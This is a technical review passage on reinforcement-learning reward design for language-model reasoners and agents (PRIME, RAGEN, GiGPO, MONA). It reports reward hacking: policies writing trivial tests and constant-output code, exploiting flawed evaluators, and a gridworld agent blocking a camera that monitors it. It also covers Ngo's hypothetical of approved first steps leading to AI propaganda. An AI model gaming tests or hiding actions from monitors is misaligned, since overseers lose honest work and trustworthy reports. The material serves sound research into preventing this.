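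The partial sum is therefore a forecast of the final score, and a token's reward is how much it changes that forecast. The forecast gives much more weight to the highest-scoring continuations. If half of the continuations would score 0 and half would score 1, the forecast is 0.97 at $\lambda=0.05$, although the average is 0.5. The forecast is also only of the score the scorer would assign, which may be wrong.

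### One round of training

The policy, the scorer and the reference begin as copies of the same model, so every token reward is initially zero. Each round then runs as follows:

1. The policy writes four answers to each of 256 problems.
2. A program checks them. A mathematics answer gets 1 or 0, and a piece of code gets the share of tests that it passes.
3. The software drops problems that the policy finds too easy or too hard, which also keeps the mix of right and wrong answers balanced for the scorer.
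4. The scorer and the reference compute a probability for every token, and the software converts these into token rewards.
5. The scorer trains on the outcome labels of the same answers.
6. The software computes separate advantages from the token rewards and the outcome rewards, then adds them.
7. The policy takes a clipped PPO update, without a KL penalty.

Leaving out discounting, token $t$ gets the advantage

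$$A_t=\sum_{s\ge t}\big(r_\varphi(y_s)-\bar r\big)+\big(R-\bar R\big)$$

where $R$ is the answer's outcome reward, and $\bar r$ and $\bar R$ are the average token reward and average outcome reward of the other answers to the problem. The token rewards come from the scorer as it was before step 5. Recomputing them after the scorer's update made the scorer more accurate but gave the policy about the same training reward.

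### Gains over the outcome reward alone

The main experiment started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model first imitated 230,000 answers from a larger Llama model, then trained on mathematics and coding problems. The baseline used the same method without the token rewards. The table gives accuracy in per cent after 240 training steps.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward alone | PRIME |
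|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMC | 30.1 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 73.2 | 78.2 |
| Minerva Math | 32.7 | 36.4 | 39.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 29.8 | 35.4 | 40.3 |
| LeetCode | 21.7 | 28.3 | 31.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.8 | 26.7 | 27.5 |
| Average | 28.8 | 36.9 | 41.0 |

PRIME's average was 36.8 at step 80 and 36.5 at step 160, so its lead over the baseline's final score appeared only in the last 80 steps. This lead is less likely to be a chance result at one checkpoint, because Cui and colleagues also report leads of 3.7% in runs of 800 steps and about 4.4% with 16 answers per problem.

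PRIME reached the baseline's training reward in 40% as many steps, which the paper reports as a 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so PRIME needed about half the baseline's training time. The paper's other main figure, a 6.9% improvement, is for reward on training problems, not test accuracy. PRIME is also much faster than methods that sample continuations to estimate the value of each position. On a model with 1.1 billion parameters, one such method, VinePPO, took 13.9 hours to reach 18.4% on a validation set, while PRIME reached 18.8% in 1.2 hours.

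Adding the token rewards raised the average score by 3.6 points with PPO, 1.8 with REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method) and 1.7 with GRPO. When the team skipped the imitation stage, the policy improved faster but stalled after about 50 steps, possibly because its answers had become too similar.

Cui and colleagues suggest that PRIME speeds up learning because its token rewards are a form of potential-based shaping. The 1999 theorem does not cover them, however, because PRIME's finished answer keeps its full score as its potential. Before the baseline, the token rewards from $t$ onwards add up to

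$$r_\varphi(y)-q_{t-1}$$

The first term is a learned score for the whole answer and is the same at every token. The second term does not depend on which token the policy chooses at $t$, so it can make the update less noisy but does not change its average direction. On average, PRIME therefore trains the policy on two outcome scores, the answer check and this learned score.

One of the team's comparisons fits this reading. Using the partial sums only as a baseline for the outcome reward gives an advantage of $R-q_{t-1}$, and this scored 36.6% on the test average. REINFORCE with the token rewards has an advantage of $R+r_\varphi(y)-q_{t-1}$ and scored 37.8%. The two advantages differ only by $r_\varphi(y)$, the score for the whole answer, which is the same at every token, so if the small gain is real, finer credit assignment did not produce it.

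### A frozen scorer against an updated one

To test whether retraining matters, Cui and colleagues trained a scorer called EurusPRM on 500,000 extra answers from Llama and Qwen models. They then used it in two runs, one with the scorer frozen and one with the usual update on every batch. To track its accuracy, they paired right answers from the policy with wrong ones and checked whether the scorer rated the right one higher.

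The frozen scorer's accuracy started high and gradually fell, while the updated scorer's accuracy rose. The policy trained with the updated scorer also earned higher outcome rewards and test scores. A third run used PRIME's standard scorer, which starts as a copy of the policy and has not been trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. This run beat both EurusPRM runs. Cui and colleagues suspect that the standard scorer benefited from learning only from the current policy's answers.

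The two EurusPRM runs began with the same scorer, so comparing them isolates the effect of updating it. The frozen scorer lost accuracy and slowed progress, though the published evidence is only one curve per run over about 240 steps. Because both runs kept the answer check in the reward, they do not test whether updating would prevent the collapses that occurred in PURE when step scores were used alone.

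When the scorer was updated during training, its size made little difference. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, scorers with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gave test averages of 32.0, 32.6 and 31.8. In the 2022 experiments, where the scorers stayed frozen, larger ones were more robust. The difference may arise because, under the law, a larger scorer mainly lowers $\beta$, and frequent retraining already limits the harm from $\beta$.

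### How much outcome labels can teach

PRIME infers rewards for tokens from labels on whole answers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study how much more data such an inference needs than learning from true step rewards. They start from a fixed collection of $n$ trajectories, each with only a total reward, and fit a function that gives every step a reward so that the sums match the totals. For any policy $\pi$ that takes $H$ steps, the error in its predicted performance is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

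$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures *state-action coverage*. For each action in each state, divide how often $\pi$ takes it by how often the policy that produced the data did; $C$ is the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a task consists of ten yes-or-no choices, the data come from coin flips, and $\pi$ always chooses yes. If the state records only which choice comes next, each yes has probability one half in the data and $C$ is 2. The sequence of ten yeses has probability 1 in 1,024, so coverage of whole trajectories is 1,024. Many earlier guarantees for learning from outcomes or preferences depended on this much larger trajectory coverage.

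When many trajectories pass through the same state, a bad reward function can't easily match the totals by having an error on one step cancel an error on another. Any path into the state can be followed by any path out of it, so the errors cancel in every combination only if they are nearly the same for every path in.

Learning from step labels needs the same kind of coverage, so outcome labels are as good as step labels up to factors that grow polynomially with $H$. These factors may be large, since the bound on the number of trajectories for a fixed error grows with the cube of $H$.

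Language models also lack the shared states that make the result powerful. Their state contains all the text so far, so two answers never share a state again once they differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action coverage then essentially becomes trajectory coverage. In the example, $C$ rises from 2 to 1,024 if the state records all earlier choices. The same problem applies to step labels, so the comparison between the two still holds, but both guarantees are weak for long answers.

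The theorem does not address how easily a policy can learn. It assumes that the true reward is among the candidates and treats any failure of the training algorithm as a separate error. It does not cover noisy gradients, slow progress, collapse, or PRIME's practice of collecting new data in every round. Step rewards could therefore still speed up or stabilise training even where outcome labels contain enough information.

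A second result supports Setlur's idea of rewarding progress. If progress is measured exactly, maximising total progress leads to the same best policy as maximising the outcome reward. Rewarding the absolute chance of success, which failed in Setlur's experiment, can lead to a policy that falls short of the best by at least a third of the maximum reward.

### Scorers without a fixed anchor

PRIME's scorer learns about correctness only from outcome labels. If a program passes its tests by printing the expected outputs, its label is 1, and the scorer learns to favour such programs. Further retraining on the same tests strengthens the error. PRIME's results come from mathematics with known answers and code with tests, where labels are easy to obtain and fairly reliable, so they do not show that the method would work with a weak outcome check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step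 Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to tasks with binary outcomes and instead trains a similar scorer on pairs of better and worse trajectories.

Several 2026 methods train the scorer and the policy together and tie the scorer's training to known outcomes. *ARCO* (2026), a method for agents that retrieve information, trains its step scores to add up to the outcome reward. For the first few epochs, the policy learns from the outcome reward alone, which gives the scorer time to adjust to new rollouts. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) filters rollouts for consistency with the outcome before retraining its scorer on them. In *OASES* (2026), a single model searches for information and evaluates intermediate states of the search, and known answers determine its reward in both roles.

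Other designs loosen the link. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates a policy and a generator of grading rubrics within every training step, using scores from a judge model. *EvoLM* (2026) alternates between training the policy and training the generator, and keeps its judge frozen. The second stage of *Sci-CoE* (2026) trains a solver and a verifier together without known answers. If both learn the same mistake, there is no answer key to correct it. The same problem arose when rewarding the majority answer led a policy to repeat one wrong answer every time. One training loop with rubrics failed similarly, with its own reward rising while performance fell.

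Even a better scorer may not remove the policy's tendency to exploit flaws in the reward. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), which also abbreviates to PRIME but is unrelated to Cui's method, reports experiments in which the evaluator changed during training. When the new evaluator blocked two of three kinds of exploit, the policy concentrated on the third. Training on a correct reward nearly eliminated the hacking, but after the flawed reward returned, hacking developed about seven times as fast as it had the first time. A scorer trained only on recent rollouts could be vulnerable to this, because once the policy stops using an exploit, the scorer gets no more examples of it and may lose the ability to penalise it.

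## Agents that act over many turns

An *agent* works in turns, whereas most of the policies described so far wrote a single answer to a single question. In each turn, the agent reads an observation, such as a web page or the state of a game, and writes some reasoning and an action. The *environment* is the program that carries out the action and returns a reply. A rollout here is the whole sequence of observations and actions, ending when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches a limit on turns.

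Rewards become sparser when an agent acts over many turns. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that one rollout in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, can take 50 turns and more than 20,000 tokens. The only reward may come at the end, for success or failure, and GRPO then gives all those tokens the same advantage.

Errors also compound. An agent that has a 95% chance of acting soundly on each turn and cannot recover from a bad action has a 77% chance of getting through five turns without an error, but only an 8% chance of getting through 50. A bad action also changes what the agent sees next, so it may have to continue from situations it rarely met in training.

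Finally, some of the text in the policy's context comes from the environment. The environment may reply differently to the same action, so the policy is no longer the only source of randomness. If the update covers the environment's text, a successful rollout also makes that text more probable, which can teach the policy to invent replies. Training software can prevent this by restricting the update to the tokens that the policy wrote. In *RAGEN*, an early study of how agent training collapses, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that such masking improved results on a puzzle game.

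### Four small environments

RAGEN is a system for training agents, and its developers used it in four environments. Three of them are simple enough to control completely:

| Environment | Task | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Choose one of two arms, named Dragon and Phoenix, in a single turn | Safe arm: always 0.15. Risky arm: 1 with a probability of 25%, otherwise 0 |
| Sokoban | Push a box onto a target in a grid, without being able to pull it back | 1 for a box on the target, −1 for a box off it, 10 for finishing, −0.1 per action |
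| Frozen Lake | Cross a slippery grid without falling into a hole; two moves in three slip sideways | 1 for reaching the goal, otherwise 0 |

The fourth, WebShop, is a simulated shopping site where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request.

Wang and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on the three small tasks and one with 3 billion on WebShop. Each batch contained eight starting situations with 16 rollouts each, and each rollout had at most five turns and ten actions. They used both PPO and GRPO to maximise the total reward of the rollout, with a small KL penalty, a small entropy bonus, and a penalty of 0.1 for replies without the required reasoning and answer tags.

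### The echo trap

On Bandit and Sokoban, PPO and GRPO both improved the policy at first, but it later collapsed, sooner with GRPO than with PPO. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was more stable than PPO, perhaps because random slips make it hard for PPO's value model to predict rewards. On WebShop, both algorithms kept working for all 100 training steps.

At the start of training on Bandit, the policy's answers contained varied guesses about what the arm names Dragon and Phoenix might imply. By step 150, they had converged on almost the same sentence choosing Dragon, without a reason. Wang and colleagues call this the *echo trap*. The policy is trained on its own text, so a phrase that earned a reward appears more often in the next batch, where it can earn a reward again. Dragon was the better arm, so in this example the policy still made the right choice even though its answers no longer included reasoning.

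The spread of rewards within a group gave the earliest warning, though not in every run. With PPO on Frozen Lake, it dropped sharply at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. On Sokoban, both fell at about step 10.

On Bandit, the spread was lowest at about step 70, and the reward peaked at step 120. The dip in spread may have been harmless. A policy that always picks the safe arm gets 0.15 every time, so its spread is zero, while one that always picks the risky arm has a spread of 0.43 from luck alone. The policy may therefore have settled on the safe arm before it discovered that the risky arm was better.

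The gradient norm spiked at about step 170 on Bandit, 110 on Sokoban and 90 on Frozen Lake. Runs were unlikely to recover afterwards, so the spikes confirmed a collapse more than they predicted it. Entropy fell steadily in a healthy GRPO run on Frozen Lake, but rose quickly or moved erratically in the GRPO runs that collapsed on Bandit and Sokoban.

### Keeping prompts with mixed results

The remedy in *RAGEN* is to rank the starting situations after each round of rollouts by the standard deviation of their rewards, and to train only on the fraction with the highest values. This removes starting situations whose rewards give no gradient and those whose rewards barely differ.

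With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of the rollouts extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. Wang and colleagues keep 25% by default, or two of the eight situations in each batch. Their full recipe, StarPO-S, also drops the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Each of these two changes delayed collapse when tested separately. The recipe made less difference on WebShop, where rewards already varied a lot.

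Even with stable training, the small model solved only 20.7% of the Sokoban puzzles and 21.5% of the Frozen Lake tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 27.7% and 26.6% without any training on them. A model trained instead to imitate 1,000 solutions found by exhaustive search reached 74.6% on Sokoban.

The agent's reasoning also shrank during training, from 307 tokens per reply to 90 on Sokoban. Removing the reasoning made little difference there: agents solved 20.7% of puzzles without it and 21.5% with it. On a version of the puzzle with unfamiliar symbols, agents trained without reasoning did better, solving 26.2% compared with 18.8%. Some successful rollouts contained false descriptions of the board, which a reward for success alone reinforces along with the moves.

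### Varied text that ignores the situation

A year later, much of the same team described a collapse that entropy does not reveal. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call it *template collapse*. The policy still varies its wording, but the wording no longer depends on the situation. For an input $X$ and the reasoning $Z$ that the policy writes about it, total variety splits into two parts:

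$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Entropy monitoring measures $H(Z\mid X)$, the variety among replies to the same input. $I(X;Z)$ is the *mutual information*, or how much the reasoning reveals about the input.

Suppose an agent ignores the board and picks one of four stock phrases at random. Its entropy for a given board is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, and the mutual information between board and phrase is zero. A second agent picks at random between two of the phrases for half of the boards and between the other two for the rest. Its entropy is lower, at 0.69, but its mutual information is also 0.69. An engineer who watched only entropy would think the first agent healthier, although only the second responds to the board.

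Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information from the training batch. They use the policy to compute how probable each piece of reasoning would be after every input in the batch, then count how often the input that produced it gives the highest probability. With 64 inputs, random guessing would be right 1.6% of the time, so a score near that level means the reasoning has become generic. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model, this score fell before the success rate did, while entropy stayed high.

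Across runs with different settings, the best of these measures had a rank correlation of 0.39 with success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures. A correlation of 0.39 is useful but leaves most of the differences between runs unexplained. When the team kept every prompt but only the rollouts with the most extreme rewards, success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, even though the estimate of mutual information fell from 0.83 to 0.20.

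### Why prompts with equal rewards may do harm

*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to an imbalance in the gradient. If the advantage is the reward minus the group's average, the part of the gradient that comes from the task has an upper limit:

$$\|g_{\text{task}}(x)\|\le C\sqrt{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

where $\text{Var}(R\mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for prompt $x$ and $C$ is a constant. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus add a gradient of their own, whatever the rewards are. Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and found that the task gradient grew with the variance while the other gradient stayed flat. On prompts with almost equal rewards, the update therefore comes mostly from terms that carry no information about how to handle that input.

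An experiment on Sokoban directly supports the link between variance and success. The team trained four policies, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by reward variance. The policy trained on the highest-variance quarter solved 21.1% of the puzzles, and the one trained on the lowest-variance quarter solved 11.0%. The two policies had similar entropies, at 2.02 and 1.87.

The role of the KL and entropy terms is less certain. If they erase the dependence on the input, weakening them should restore it, but changing their strength mainly shifted entropy and rarely moved a run to high mutual information. The bound also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which enlarges small differences in reward. Under GRPO, prompts with low reward variance may instead harm training because this division amplifies noise.

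The revised filter ranks prompts by variance and keeps the top ones until they account for at least 90% of the total. If eight prompts have variances of 6, 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, the total is 16 and the filter keeps the first four, which add up to 15. When most prompts give equal rewards, it keeps fewer. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's highest success rate during training, in per cent, without and with the filter.

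| Algorithm | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 |
| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 |

MetaMathQA is a set of mathematics questions that the agent may attempt several times, and in Countdown the agent must write an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Across all 40 comparisons, which include other models and image inputs, the filter raised peak performance in 30 and lowered it in eight. Peak performance does not show whether the policy kept its performance until the end of the run.

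The large gain on Sokoban partly reflects a weak baseline. All these runs divided 128 rollouts among eight prompts. In a separate test with the same budget, an unfiltered run with 128 prompts and one rollout each solved 23.6% of the puzzles, the same share as a filtered run with eight prompts. Filtering still helped at intermediate settings. With 32 prompts and four rollouts each, it raised success from 24.2% to 27.4% and cut the time per training step by 41%.

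Randomness in the environment weakens the filter because rewards then vary even when the agent acts the same way. On Frozen Lake, the filter's clear advantage lasted up to 50% randomness and disappeared at 80% to 100%. The filter also fails when all prompts have similar reward variances, since it then discards data almost arbitrarily. In one GRPO run on Frozen Lake, it lowered performance by 5 points. The standard deviation of the variances in that run was only 0.33 times their mean, while the ratio on Sokoban was above 1. Engineers can compute this ratio from a single batch before training.

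### Comparing actions from the same state

Filtering the training prompts does not separate good actions from bad ones within a rollout. Feng's method, GiGPO, separates them without a learned scorer or extra rollouts. Rollouts of the same task often pass through the same state, such as one page of search results, partly because agents return to states they have already visited. GiGPO collects the actions taken from each such state and compares what followed them.

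For action $a_t$ in rollout $i$, the advantage has two levels:

$$A(a_t^{(i)})=\frac{R(\tau_i)-\bar R}{F}+\omega\,\frac{R_t^{(i)}-\bar R_s}{F_s},\qquad R_t^{(i)}=\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k^{(i)}$$

The first term is the usual comparison of whole rollouts within a group, where $R(\tau_i)$ is a rollout's total reward and $\bar R$ is the group average. In the second term, $R_t^{(i)}$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onwards, and $\bar R_s$ is its average over all visits to the same state $s$. The divisors $F$ and $F_s$ are either standard deviations or 1. Feng and colleagues set the weight $\omega$ to 1.

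Suppose two rollouts start from the same page of search results, and only the right purchase earns a reward of 1. In rollout A, the agent opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. In rollout B, it moves to the next page of results and never finds the item. With $\gamma=0.9$ and both divisors set to 1, the advantages are:

| Action | Discounted reward | Whole-rollout term | Same-state term | Advantage |
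|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open wrong item | 0.729 | 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.686 |
| A: go back | 0.81 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A: open right item | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.357 | 0.857 |
| A: buy | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: go to next page | 0 | −0.5 | −0.543 | −1.043 |

The whole-rollout term alone would give all four actions in rollout A an advantage of 0.5. GiGPO ranks the three choices on the results page correctly, but opening the wrong item gets a higher advantage than it would without the second term, because the one choice that led to failure scored lower. The gap between the wrong and the right item comes entirely from discounting, which makes detours less valuable. Discounting also provides a signal when every rollout succeeds, since shorter routes score higher. If every rollout fails, all the rewards are zero and neither term provides a signal.

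Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on two Qwen2.5 models, with eight rollouts per task. The table gives average success rates (%) over three random seeds.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO, dividing by standard deviation | 86.7 | 65.0 | 90.8 | 72.8 |
| GiGPO, divisor 1 | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

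The standard deviations across seeds for GRPO and GiGPO ranged from 1.3 to 5.2 points, so GiGPO's lead of 13 to 14 points on ALFWorld is convincing, while its lead of 7 to 11 points on WebShop is somewhat less secure. Removing either term of the advantage lowered success on both benchmarks. Finding the repeated states added less than 0.002% to the training time.

Both benchmarks are closed simulations in which exactly the same state can recur, but an agent that edits a large program may never see the same state twice. In that case, each comparison would contain a single action, the second term would be zero, and GiGPO would reduce to GRPO.

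Comparing steps taken from identical states can still be misleading, because the policy's input also includes its history. An agent that has already rejected an item is in a different position from one that has just arrived on the same page. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, presented at ICLR 2026, reports that this mismatch can severely bias the advantage estimates. Its method places each step in several groups, according to how closely the histories match, and combines the results. In *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Song and colleagues criticise existing methods for treating rollouts as separate sequences even when they pass through the same states.

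### Rewards for turns and tool calls

A designer can also reward individual turns directly, but this risks rewarding the agent for mere activity, as happened with the simulated cyclist that rode in circles. In Sokoban, the −1 for a box off the target keeps an agent from accumulating reward by repeatedly pushing a box on and off the target. In MetaMathQA, the reward for a correct answer halves with each retry, which similarly discourages repeated guessing.

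Tool calls raise the same problem. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from ToolRL, a study of reward design, that rewarding only the final outcome gives an agent too little information to improve its choice of tools. The paper also describes EVO-RAG, which scores each of an agent's searches for relevance, redundancy and efficiency. EVO-RAG reduced searching and improved answers to questions that require several pieces of information. The redundancy score is important because an agent scored on relevance alone would be rewarded again for repeating a successful search.

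A price on extra actions can be too high as well. Repantis and colleagues trained a small program to decide how many tools to show a language model. The program goes down a ranked list one tool at a time and chooses when to stop. If the list then contains the right tool, the reward is

$$\log_2\frac{N}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of tools shown and $N$ is the number available. With 50 tools available, success with one tool earns 5.6 and success with five earns 3.3. An alternative reward, $2/(K+1)$, falls faster, from 1 to 0.33.

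In tests on ToolBench, a collection of tool-use tasks, the program trained with the alternative reward showed 1.5 tools on average and included the right one for 47.6% of requests. With the logarithmic reward, it showed 4.4 tools and included the right one for 61.9%. When the right tool ranked between sixth and twentieth, the program never included it with the alternative reward and included it for 16.7% of requests with the logarithmic reward. Always showing five tools did slightly better overall, at 64.7%, but never succeeded on those harder requests. The program is far simpler than a language model, so the experiment only illustrates how the shape of a penalty can make an agent stop too early.

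RAGEN's penalty for badly formatted replies is another turn-level reward, and agents can avoid it without reasoning about the task. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues found runs in which nearly every reply had the required format while mutual information was low. The agents filled the space for reasoning with text that had little to do with the situation. A format check only tests whether this text is present, so training agents to write useful reasoning requires a reward that depends on its content.

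## MONA: approval of each action in place of later outcomes

An agent can exploit a flawed reward through several actions that each look harmless. Suppose a language model has to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself, and gets more reward when more of its own tests pass. It can write ten correct tests whose expected answers are all 0, then a program that always returns 0. The program passes every test but doesn't do the task. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired plan in which at least two steps are necessary for the reward and no single step is sufficient.

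Scoring each step does not necessarily prevent this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action also gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so an action that sets up a large later reward becomes more probable even if its own score is mediocre. Engineers can lower that score once they recognise the plan. Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind designed MONA (*myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*) to work even for plans nobody recognises. An overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and the action gets no credit for rewards from later steps.

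### The two objectives

Let $r_i^I$ be the immediate reward for action $a_i$, $r_i^A$ the overseer's approval of it, and $r_i$ the sum of the two. When the policy chooses action $i$ out of $T$, the objectives are

$$\text{Ordinary: }\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\Big[r_i+\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{j-i}r_j\Big]\qquad\quad\text{MONA: }\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_i^I+r_i^A\big]$$

Leaving out the baseline, MONA removes this part of the policy-gradient update:

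$$\sum_{i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{j-i}r_j$$

For the model that writes tests and then code, MONA removes only the term that multiplies the gradient for the tests by the reward for the code. The reward for the code still trains the code. Farquhar and colleagues implement this by splitting each finished rollout into single-action episodes and then running the usual update. Each action is a whole turn, which may be thousands of tokens long.

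Delta also credits each step with only its own step score, but it applies the success reward to every step. GiGPO's turn-level comparisons use rewards from later turns. In a podcast interview, Filan (2025) asked MONA co-author David Lindner how MONA differs from process supervision. Lindner answered that "process supervision" once meant much the same thing as MONA, but now usually refers to step rewards whose sum the policy maximises.

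### Writing tests, then code

The first experiment used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. The model already solved such problems well, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for training to improve it.

In the first turn, the policy wrote ten tests. A frozen Gemini 1.5 Flash rated them for validity and correctness but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. In the second turn, the policy wrote the code. Its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The test reward had a tenth of the weight of the code reward.

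Both methods received exactly these rewards. The table works out the credit for the tests in two invented rollouts, without discounting:

| Rollout | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit to tests, ordinary | Credit to tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied tests; 200 characters of code pass seven | 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Ten trivial tests; 50 characters of code pass all | 0.2 | 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

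The trivial tests earn 0.6 more reward than the other set under ordinary training, and all of that difference comes from the second turn. MONA gives both sets the same reward.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both methods had improved the code, but ordinary training was already producing narrower tests. One problem asked for a function that capitalises the first and last letter of each word in a string. The ordinary policy tested it only on single words and an empty string, while the MONA policy also tested it on whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary policy was clearly hacking the reward. On a list-sorting problem, it repeated the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later in training, it tended to write programs that return a constant.

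Across ten runs per method, ordinary training earned more reward on the tests the policy wrote, but MONA's programs did better on separate tests the policy never saw. The MONA policy also tried trivial tests during training, so it did not avoid the hack merely by failing to find it.

Filan pointed out that if trivial tests earn as much as good ones, as in the table, MONA gives the policy no reason to write good ones. Lindner gave two reasons why it did so anyway. The model rarely wrote trivial tests before training, and nothing pushed it towards them. The rating model also probably gave slightly higher scores to broader tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team did not run a version that scored correctness alone. The experiment therefore shows that later reward caused the hacking, but the quality of MONA's tests may have depended heavily on the rater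 rewarding qualities its instructions did not mention.

### Blocking the camera

The second experiment, Camera Dropbox, uses a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box falling in. The agent gains a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and an episode lasts at most 50 moves. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. If this takes 12 extra moves, the agent loses another 0.12 but gains another 1.

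Most moves earn no immediate reward, so a myopic agent needs approval to guide it to the hole. Farquhar's team computed this approval from a well-behaved policy that always pushes in a single box. A move's approval is the expected reward from following that policy afterwards. Blocking the camera brings the policy no closer to its goal, and the policy would not push in a second box once the camera was blocked, so blocking it earns no extra approval.

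The grid is small enough to compute the best policy exactly for any *optimisation horizon*, the number of moves over which the agent adds up rewards. MONA uses a horizon of one move, and with it the agent pushed in one box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera when it started from some positions, and eventually from nearly all of them. In a variant where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent behaved well at longer horizons.

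The team also used PPO to train a small neural network, ten times with MONA and ten times without it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, read the final rates from the released data. Networks trained with ordinary PPO hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did as intended in 7.7%, while those trained with MONA hacked it in 0.0% and did as intended in 99.9%. This confirms the published result using the original data, not an independent rerun.

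Farquhar's team tested whether MONA works only when approval steers the agent away from the hack before it discovers the extra reward. They started MONA from a policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many training steps as MONA had needed from scratch. Changing the incentive was therefore enough to remove the hack, at least in this small environment.

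### Incentives that remain

The paper states the argument as a theorem. When a policy trained with MONA chooses an action, it can gain by influencing the immediate state, reward and approval, but not by influencing any later state or reward. An ordinary policy can also gain by influencing later states and rewards. The proof only shows which quantities enter the objective, so the theorem describes what is rewarded during training and does not guarantee how the trained policy will behave.

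The policy can still gain reward by misleading the overseer within a single action. In the coding experiment, some programs treated every test as a special case, which passes even a good set of tests without solving the problem. The penalty for long code removed the advantage of this hack. Farquhar and colleagues argue that engineers can detect and fix single-action hacks more easily, because one action offers fewer ways to deceive an overseer and has less effect on the world. They advise choosing steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. Their argument is a practical judgement, and a very capable system could do serious harm in one step.

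Approval can also reward the start of a bad plan. Filan illustrates this with a 2020 argument by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer foresees that the book will sell well, but not that it will turn into propaganda for AI. The overseer approves of the paragraph, so training reinforces the first step of the plan even though that step gets no credit for later rewards.

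According to Filan, the danger is greatest when the overseer foresees that a plan will succeed but not how the agent will achieve that success. An overseer who cannot see where the plan leads has no reason to approve of its first step, and one who foresees everything disapproves. Lindner accepted this, but thought such partial foresight less likely than either extreme. The gridworld results cannot settle the question, because the team tested imperfect approval by adding random noise, which Lindner considers more benign than a systematic bias in the overseer's judgement.

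### Plans that the overseer cannot foresee

MONA limits brilliant plans as well as harmful ones, because an overseer may not recognise a brilliant action in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game that included Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer who rated the move before seeing the rest of the game would probably have given it low approval, so Farquhar and colleagues think a program trained with MONA would have been very unlikely to learn it.

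Filan doubts the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Other innovations in Go looked bad until players had followed them for about ten moves, so an overseer who looks a little further ahead might approve of those too. Filan proposes training a Go program with approval from a strong amateur-level player and measuring how far it surpasses that player.

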